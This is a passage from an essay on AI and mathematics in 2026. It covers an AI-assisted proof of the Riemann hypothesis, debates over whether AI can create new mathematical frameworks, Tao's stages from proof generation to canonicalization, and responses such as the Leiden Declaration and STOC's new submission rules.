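Zador also compares the proof to the brute-force search of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Alpöge's timeline doesn't fit the comparison very well. He and Claude started from a particular analogy and spent weeks looking for a substitute for one missing part.

### Masullo's draft

On the day Alpöge announced his proof, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad had been reading it for months, and Vakil had intended to wait another year before posting it. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

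Masullo's draft is therefore not an established second proof. Problems in a draft of that length may be repairable, as the gap in Wiles's proof was. But the theorem is now known, so fewer people may be willing to spend months repairing the draft unless it contains ideas they can use elsewhere.

### Where the proof falls on the scale of novelty

The proof is at least a recombination (degree 2), because it combines theta lifts, Galois representations and Stepanov's idea, which nobody had connected on this problem before. The chain of lifts also has a good claim to be a new method (degree 3), and others have already reused it. On 29 November Liu and the company AxiomMath independently released proofs of the Riemann hypothesis for the zeta functions of two large classes of number fields. One class consists of fields whose members have only real values, and the other of fields formed by adding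 the square root of a negative number, like those in the unit distance counterexample. Both proofs use the same determinant strategy but extend it in different ways. Liu enlarges the field and descends to the original one, while AxiomMath starts with the real fields and uses a known formula about averages.

Nothing in the written versions so far requires a new framework (degree 4) or a replacement (degree 5). Liu defines many auxiliary objects for this proof, but number theorists have not had time to find out whether any is worth studying for its own sake. The automorphic determinant is perhaps the most likely candidate. Hilbert's work on invariants also looked like only a new method in its first year.

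It is also unclear how much of the machinery the theorem needs. A simplification like Stepanov's for curves might remove the Galois representations, or even the theta lifts. The new method may also apply more widely than it has so far. Number theorists expect the same statement about zeros to hold for automorphic L-functions in general, but none of these proofs covers the general case.

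## The dispute at the end of 2026: can AI produce new frameworks?

So far, no AI result from 2026 has needed a new mathematical framework. Some people conclude that AI systems cannot build one, because these systems learn from existing mathematics. Others reply that systems capable of research have existed for only about a year, and that algebraists took about thirty years to build a field around Hilbert's theorem of 1888. Tao and many others are more concerned with how AI is changing mathematicians' work, which could matter a great deal even if the theory stays the same.

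### Whether learning from old mathematics rules out new concepts

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models lack abduction, the philosopher C. S. Peirce's term for proposing a new explanation. Deduction applies a known rule to a case, and induction generalises a rule from many cases. For example, astronomers could learn by induction that planets move in ellipses, but Newton needed abduction to propose that a force between the sun and the planets is responsible. Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly have done the deductive part of Einstein's work on general relativity, but considers such models "structurally incapable" of the jump to the theory's axioms. Einstein had too little data to generalise from, and nobody can deduce axioms, since deductions start from them.

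This argument fits physics better than mathematics. The axioms of a physical theory have to match the world, so Zahavy proposes giving models a consistent internal simulation of the world. Mathematicians can adopt any consistent definitions and keep the ones that prove useful. A program could in principle do the same by trying many definitions, although nobody has found a good way to judge early on which ones will be useful.

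An older argument would rule out new concepts for people as well. As Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) recount in *Nothing from Something*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor held that nobody can learn a concept more powerful than the ones they already have, because they would need the old concepts to state their first guess about the new one. The complex numbers suggest an answer. Bombelli's rules for the square root of −1 seemed to go beyond the real numbers, but in the 1830s William Rowan Hamilton defined a complex number as a pair of real numbers that multiply by the rule

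(a, b) × (c, d) = (ac − bd, ad + bc).

The pair (a, 0) behaves like the real number a, and (0, 1) × (0, 1) = (−1, 0), so (0, 1) is a square root of −1. The definition uses only addition, subtraction and multiplication of real numbers. Mathematicians in Bombelli's time could have followed it, but they had no reason to think of it.

Other human frameworks also grew out of earlier work. Hilbert started from Gordan's problem, and Weil rebuilt algebraic geometry to make the Italians' methods work over finite fields. So learning from existing mathematics does not by itself prevent AI systems from building frameworks. A few researchers have tried to test whether current systems can do so.

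### Small models that have never seen zero

Zeng and colleagues tested whether a language model can discover zero. They trained small models on 10,000 problems with two to four single-digit numbers, such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13, and left out every problem in which zero was one of the numbers or the answer. The symbol 0 appeared only as the last digit of answers such as 10. The models then had to solve problems like 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0. Before the arithmetic training, the researchers had taught some of the models English from web pages with nearly all the numerals and mathematical symbols removed, to test whether knowing ordinary language would help.

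None of the models learned to handle zero, and neither did two larger ones with a billion parameters. But when 64 of the 10,000 training problems contained zero, a model that had learned English solved more than 60% of the test problems, and with 1,024 such examples it solved more than 90%. A model that had not learned English needed about twice as many examples to do equally well.

The researchers also repeated the test with each of the other digits left out. Zero and nine were the hardest to recover, and digits in the middle were the easiest. In base 8, the hardest were zero and seven. One explanation is that a model can place a missing 5 between 4 and 6 but has less information for placing a digit at either end. If so, these models are better at filling gaps in what they have learned than at going beyond it.

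It is unclear how much of this applies to the systems that prove theorems, because most of the models in the experiment were the size of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and they had to answer without writing out any intermediate steps. People were also slow to discover zero. Babylonian scribes used a mark to tell 3,601 from 61 in their base-60 notation, but the first formal account of zero as a number is Brahmagupta's, from 628 AD, more than two thousand years after Babylonian place notation began. No individual could reasonably have been expected to discover zero alone from a list of sums.

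### Models trained only on old texts

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed the harder test of training a model only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity, which Einstein presented in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthroughs?"; Zhang, 2026) describes attempts at similar tests, drawing on a report in *Nature*.

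An independent researcher trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on texts from before 1900. The researcher then gave it descriptions of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and of the thought experiment about a lift that helped Einstein towards general relativity. One of its answers included the idea that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But the model did not develop this idea, and most of its answers only imitated the language of old physics books.

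*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on texts from before 1931. Given a few example programs in Python, a language that appeared sixty years later, the model wrote some correct programs of its own. As in the experiment with zero, it could pick up an unfamiliar concept from examples, but people had invented the concept and supplied the examples.

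These tests depend on keeping anything written after the cutoff date out of the training data. Zhang reports that the 1930 model sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly, although Levine and colleagues describe such models as free of contamination "by construction". A misdated book in a digital archive is enough to let later knowledge in. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures this leakage with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Its checks include how improbable a model rates the description of each event and whether it can answer a question about the event. Even a correct answer about an event before the cutoff may come from a modern account that slipped into the training data.

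*AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues) instead uses modern models and rewrites known discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms. This avoids the shortage of old texts, but a modern model's training data probably covers the discoveries, so the model may still recognise them.

Zhang also describes an experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and colleagues. They gave a model many simulated solar systems that obey Newton's laws, to see whether it would find the law of gravity. It came up with a different wrong law for each system. A model can evidently learn from data without finding the simple concept behind it.

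The failures fit Zahavy's view, but they are weak evidence about the strongest systems. Models trained only on text from before 1911 are far less capable than those that proved theorems in 2026, because much less text survives from that period than is on the web today. The tests also concern physics and general knowledge, and a test in mathematics would be easier to score. Researchers could give a capable model only the mathematics of 1887, ask it about invariants, and use Lean to check any proof it produces of Hilbert's basis theorem. They would still have to judge whether the model treated the property in that theorem as worth studying for its own sake, as Emmy Noether did.

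### Counterexamples, known techniques and the results since August

*No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), an August essay on the website of security expert Bruce Schneier, divides AI results into two kinds. Some are counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove, such as the Jacobian conjecture. Others apply known techniques to problems where experts had not thought of using them. According to the essay, no AI result had required an extensive new theory, and no AI system had developed a substantial new conceptual framework. The essay adds that this will probably change "sooner rather than later".

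The division was already a little too simple. The April proof about primitive sets did more than apply a known technique to a new problem, because it introduced a rule that other people soon reused. Mullainathan, whom Zhang quotes, calls even the unit distance result a genuine conceptual advance because the model introduced some small new abstractions, though he agrees that it combined ideas from the literature.

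Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* lists ten results that OpenAI announced on 1 August. Several of them establish a general statement instead of refuting one. For example, one gives the largest possible volume, in every dimension, of a convex body whose centre of mass is its only interior point with whole-number coordinates. In the plane, the largest area was already known to be 4.5. The triangle with corners (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2) has this area, and its only interior point with whole-number coordinates is its centre of mass, (0, 0). Proving that no such shape has a larger area takes an argument about all of them, which a search for examples cannot provide.

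Most of the results after August fit the essay's description fairly well. The September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations extended a method that people had developed, and the October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis recombined known techniques. The November proof of the full Riemann hypothesis fits less well, because its chain of theta lifts is arguably a new method. The claim that AI only applies known techniques is therefore weaker than it was in August, though the claim that no AI system has developed a new framework has held up.

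That is less informative than it may seem because, as far as the announcements show, people mostly asked these systems to settle particular problems, and nobody would expect a system told to find a proof to produce a new theory. A framework also needs people who use it. If an AI system had come up in August with a definition as important as Noether's, mathematicians would hardly have had time to notice by December. Alpöge's announced proof of the abc conjecture may be a better test once it is public, since Alpöge says the key was finding the right definition.

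### Proofs that nobody understands

De Toffoli and Duede base their objection to AI proofs on what they think a proof is for. A proof gives readers a reason to believe its conclusion without relying on an expert's word, because in principle they can check every step themselves. De Toffoli and Duede admit that mathematicians' proofs usually have gaps and often contain small mistakes. The standard explanation of why these proofs still work is that somebody could turn them into formal ones, which makes formal proof look like the ideal. Now that AI systems produce formal proofs in bulk, De Toffoli and Duede think mathematicians may want a different ideal, in which a proof has to be intelligible and shareable.

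*Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* (Enayat, 2026) raises a similar concern, drawing on the philosopher Yehuda Rav. In a 1999 essay, Rav argued that most of the knowledge in a proof is missing from the theorem it proves. Proofs contain methods, constructions and connections to other problems, and mathematicians reuse these more than the theorems. Rav imagined a machine, PYTHIAGORA, that could decide any properly formulated problem. Its owners would know which statements are true but would have none of the methods that proofs contain.

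These are good reasons to want more than a certificate, but they don't show that the Riemann hypothesis is still unproved. Tao takes a more moderate position. He would call even a computer-verified proof "incomplete" if no human can properly explain it, and he thinks people should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it.

The Riemann proof was hard to understand when it came out. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later said the figure of 250,000 pages for the unreleased written version was a joke. That version has about 60,000 pages, and Alpöge expects that most of them are unnecessary. But by early December mathematicians had much shorter versions to study, Liu and AxiomMath had extended the method, and the people who had hoped to find new ideas in the proof were finding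 some. De Toffoli and Duede's title calls the result "an empty triumph", which seems wrong for a proof that led to this much work in two weeks.

In *AI is turning math into a science*, Cutts (2026) writes that mathematicians are used to being "telescope and astronomer in one" and that AI is separating the two roles. An astronomer can learn from an image that nobody can explain yet. An unintelligible proof can be useful in the same way, with the advantage that anyone patient enough can examine every step of the argument.

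### Tao's five stages, from generation to canonicalization

Tao compares the present to the crisis in the foundations of mathematics from about 1900 to 1930, which forced mathematicians to write down their axioms. He thinks they will now have to write down their values, such as what they reward and what they regard as understood. In a case study of problem solving, he starts with the goal of solving as many problems as possible and adds a stage whenever he finds a way to meet the goal without getting what mathematicians want.

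1. Generation: someone produces a proof. This alone would reward false proofs, and mathematicians already receive a steady stream of supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis by email.
2. Verification: a person or a program such as Lean checks the proof. It may still be impossible to follow.
3. Exposition: someone writes the proof up clearly. Tao finds that AI-written texts often spend a long time on trivial steps and hurry through the most interesting ones.
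4. Digestion: other mathematicians accept the result and build on it. This depends on referees and readers, so authors cannot do it alone.
5. Canonicalization: mathematicians give the result "its right proof rather than its first proof", and put it in textbooks. Tao considers this the slowest stage and the most valuable.

Exposition can also be too smooth. An apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma shows readers where the author had difficulty, and so where to slow down. As a young mathematician, Tao covered a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes. By working through such papers, he came to understand how Bourgain thought, and eventually he sought them out.

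When proofs were hard to find, the five stages usually went together. Solving a famous problem tended to produce a technique, a group of people who used it and eventually a textbook, so the number of solved problems was a reasonable measure of progress. With AI, the first two stages take much less effort than the others. Tao calls this a move from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance", and expects unverified, unexplained and undigested proofs to pile up. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) estimates that the original Riemann archive alone probably has more lines of Lean than people have ever written. Journals, prizes and hiring committees developed when proofs were scarce.

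AI tools train on the output of canonicalization, so a breakdown in the later stages could eventually harm the tools too, because newer mathematics would reach them only in raw form. But AI companies can also use training data that models generate and software can check. Zeng and colleagues note that the leading open theorem provers learn largely from such data. It could keep systems improving at finding proofs, though it is less clear that it would give them better definitions.

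Tao's argument does not imply that AI cannot build theories. He treats theory building as at least as important as problem solving, and as needing a separate analysis.

### Häggström's forecast

In May 2026 the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *A paradigm shift in mathematics*, predicted a faster and more radical change. He has some credibility as a sceptic. When colleagues forecast in 2004 that numerical computing would soon be at the centre of all mathematics, he replied with an essay that had the same title followed by a question mark.

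Häggström's best guess was that within 6 to 12 months any PhD student in mathematics would be able to produce an acceptable thesis in a week. His main evidence was an experiment by Gowers, who had given GPT-5.5 Pro some research questions. In under two hours the model built on a student's earlier work to get a result that Gowers thought would make "a perfectly reasonable chapter" of a thesis in combinatorics. Gowers pointed out that the result relied heavily on the student's ideas, but also that much good human mathematics combines existing knowledge and techniques. He guessed that by 2029 mathematical research would have changed "out of all recognition".

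Later events make the forecast look plausible. *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026) describes a July test in which Ronnie Cheng and two colleagues gave an AI system called Danus a problem that Cheng had just solved but not yet published. Danus found an equivalent proof and wrote a paper without access to Cheng's. But one paper is less than a thesis, and Cheng had chosen the problem. A student who uses AI still has to find a question that examiners think is worth a thesis. The twelve months in Häggström's forecast end in May 2027.

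Häggström's paradigm shift is a change in who does mathematical research and how quickly, so it could happen without any new framework. In Kitcher's terms, the language and accepted statements of mathematics could stay the same while mathematicians changed their views about which questions matter and what their subject is for. McBurnett quotes a similar forecast by Tao, that mathematics is entering an "industrial era" of large-scale work, and compares it to the change in physics, where some collaborations have thousands of authors.

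### The Leiden Declaration and the STOC rules

Mathematicians began to organise a response before most of these results appeared. In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues (2026) describe a workshop they held in Leiden in September 2025. They worry that mathematicians will start to consider a problem significant because the tools can handle it. They also ask what will count as a discovery if computers can write formal proofs, and suggest it might be an important conjecture or an argument that explains something.

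The workshop led to the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), published on 2 June and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union. Its 23 recommendations include asking individual mathematicians to disclose the tools they use, try to find and credit the sources of an AI result, and reserve authorship for people. Universiteit Leiden's summary, *Leiden Declaration* (2026), asks how anyone can tell whether an AI proof is genuinely new or a clever reworking of earlier ideas. Better attribution would help, since it is hard to judge what a proof adds without tracing what it took from earlier papers.

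Gowers attended the workshop but did not sign the declaration. He explained his decision in July, in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, when more than 3,000 people had already signed. According to Quanta Magazine, he agrees that the unit distance proof used difficult mathematics by humans, but he thinks no human should get credit for the solution. Among AI companies, OpenAI now signs its mathematical papers with the company's name, Anthropic lists Claude as the author, and Google DeepMind lists its researchers. David Holmes, who helped write the declaration, notes that an author used to be the person who had the idea, wrote the text, took responsibility for it and could answer questions about it. An AI system can do only some of these things.

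More confrontational responses followed OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement in September. According to Weinreich, more than 100 mathematicians founded an Association for Human Mathematics the next day, and it soon had about 700 members. Two days after its founding, a group of Fields medallists published a statement about a "severe misalignment" between AI companies and mathematicians, and 8,000 people endorsed the statement.

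STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has gone further and changed its rules. Its program committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier for people to write papers they do not understand, even on important problems. Each author may submit at most five papers, all submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and every paper needs a video in which an author explains it. Authors and reviewers may use AI. The video requirement resembles Tao's idea that authors should be able to give a good talk, but it does not reduce the number of papers much. The public list in November had 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as each of the previous two conferences received.

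### Whether AI can do the digestion too

If AI systems can explain and simplify proofs, the pile-up that Tao expects may not last long. In 2026 they did a good deal of this work, helping Sernau and Liu rewrite the Riemann proof and finding missing hypotheses in the classification of finite simple groups. But people directed the work in both cases, and on the primitive set problem people had to supply the clear explanation themselves.

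Weinreich doubts that people contribute much even when they appear to be digesting a proof. He points out that Tao disclosed using AI-generated explanations for his post on the Jacobian counterexample, which had looked like an example of what mathematicians can still offer. Weinreich compares this to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The novice is certain to either win one game and lose the other or draw both, while only relaying the grandmasters' moves. Weinreich adds that mathematicians understand best what they have written themselves, so people will understand less if AI writes the papers.

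The comparison also suggests how to tell a messenger from someone who understands the proof. The novice would lose at once to a third grandmaster, whereas a mathematician who has digested a proof can answer questions the text doesn't cover and apply its idea to another problem, whoever wrote the first explanation. Tao's talk and the STOC video are tests of this kind, although a rehearsed video is a weaker test than live questions. Hexagon, a new preprint server, instead asks contributors how much of an AI-written text they understand.

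AI systems have shown much less ability at canonicalization, which includes shortening proofs but also deciding which definitions and level of generality a field should adopt. In Gangloff's study, a language model did little better than chance at identifying the main definitions. But canonicalization is slow for people too, so a few months of evidence cannot show that AI systems are bad at it.

### Disagreements about evidence and about the meaning of progress

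Mathematicians can test whether AI systems invent concepts that people adopt by recording which definitions in AI-written proofs were new and checking in five years which of them appear in other people's work. If several do, the claim that AI only recombines existing ideas will be false. If AI systems keep solving famous problems but nobody adopts their definitions, that claim will be much stronger than it is now. Häggström's forecast about theses is also easy to test, for example by having examiners grade AI-assisted and ordinary theses without knowing which is which.

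By contrast, no experiment can settle the dispute over the word "proof", because the two sides want different things from proofs. De Toffoli and Duede could agree with the people who certified the Riemann proof on every fact about the Lean code, including who understands it, and still disagree about whether it deserved to be called a proof in November.

Weinreich and Häggström also disagree partly about values. Weinreich accepts that AI systems can write papers, but he opposes using them because, like Thurston, he thinks mathematicians value the practice of mathematics for its own sake, and a machine cannot do that for them. Someone who measures progress by the number of questions settled can reasonably call 2026 the best year in the history of mathematics. If the measure is how much people understand, the judgment will have to wait until mathematicians have digested the year's proofs, and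 Beltrami's model, which takes a page to explain, may turn out to have added more to understanding than many of them.
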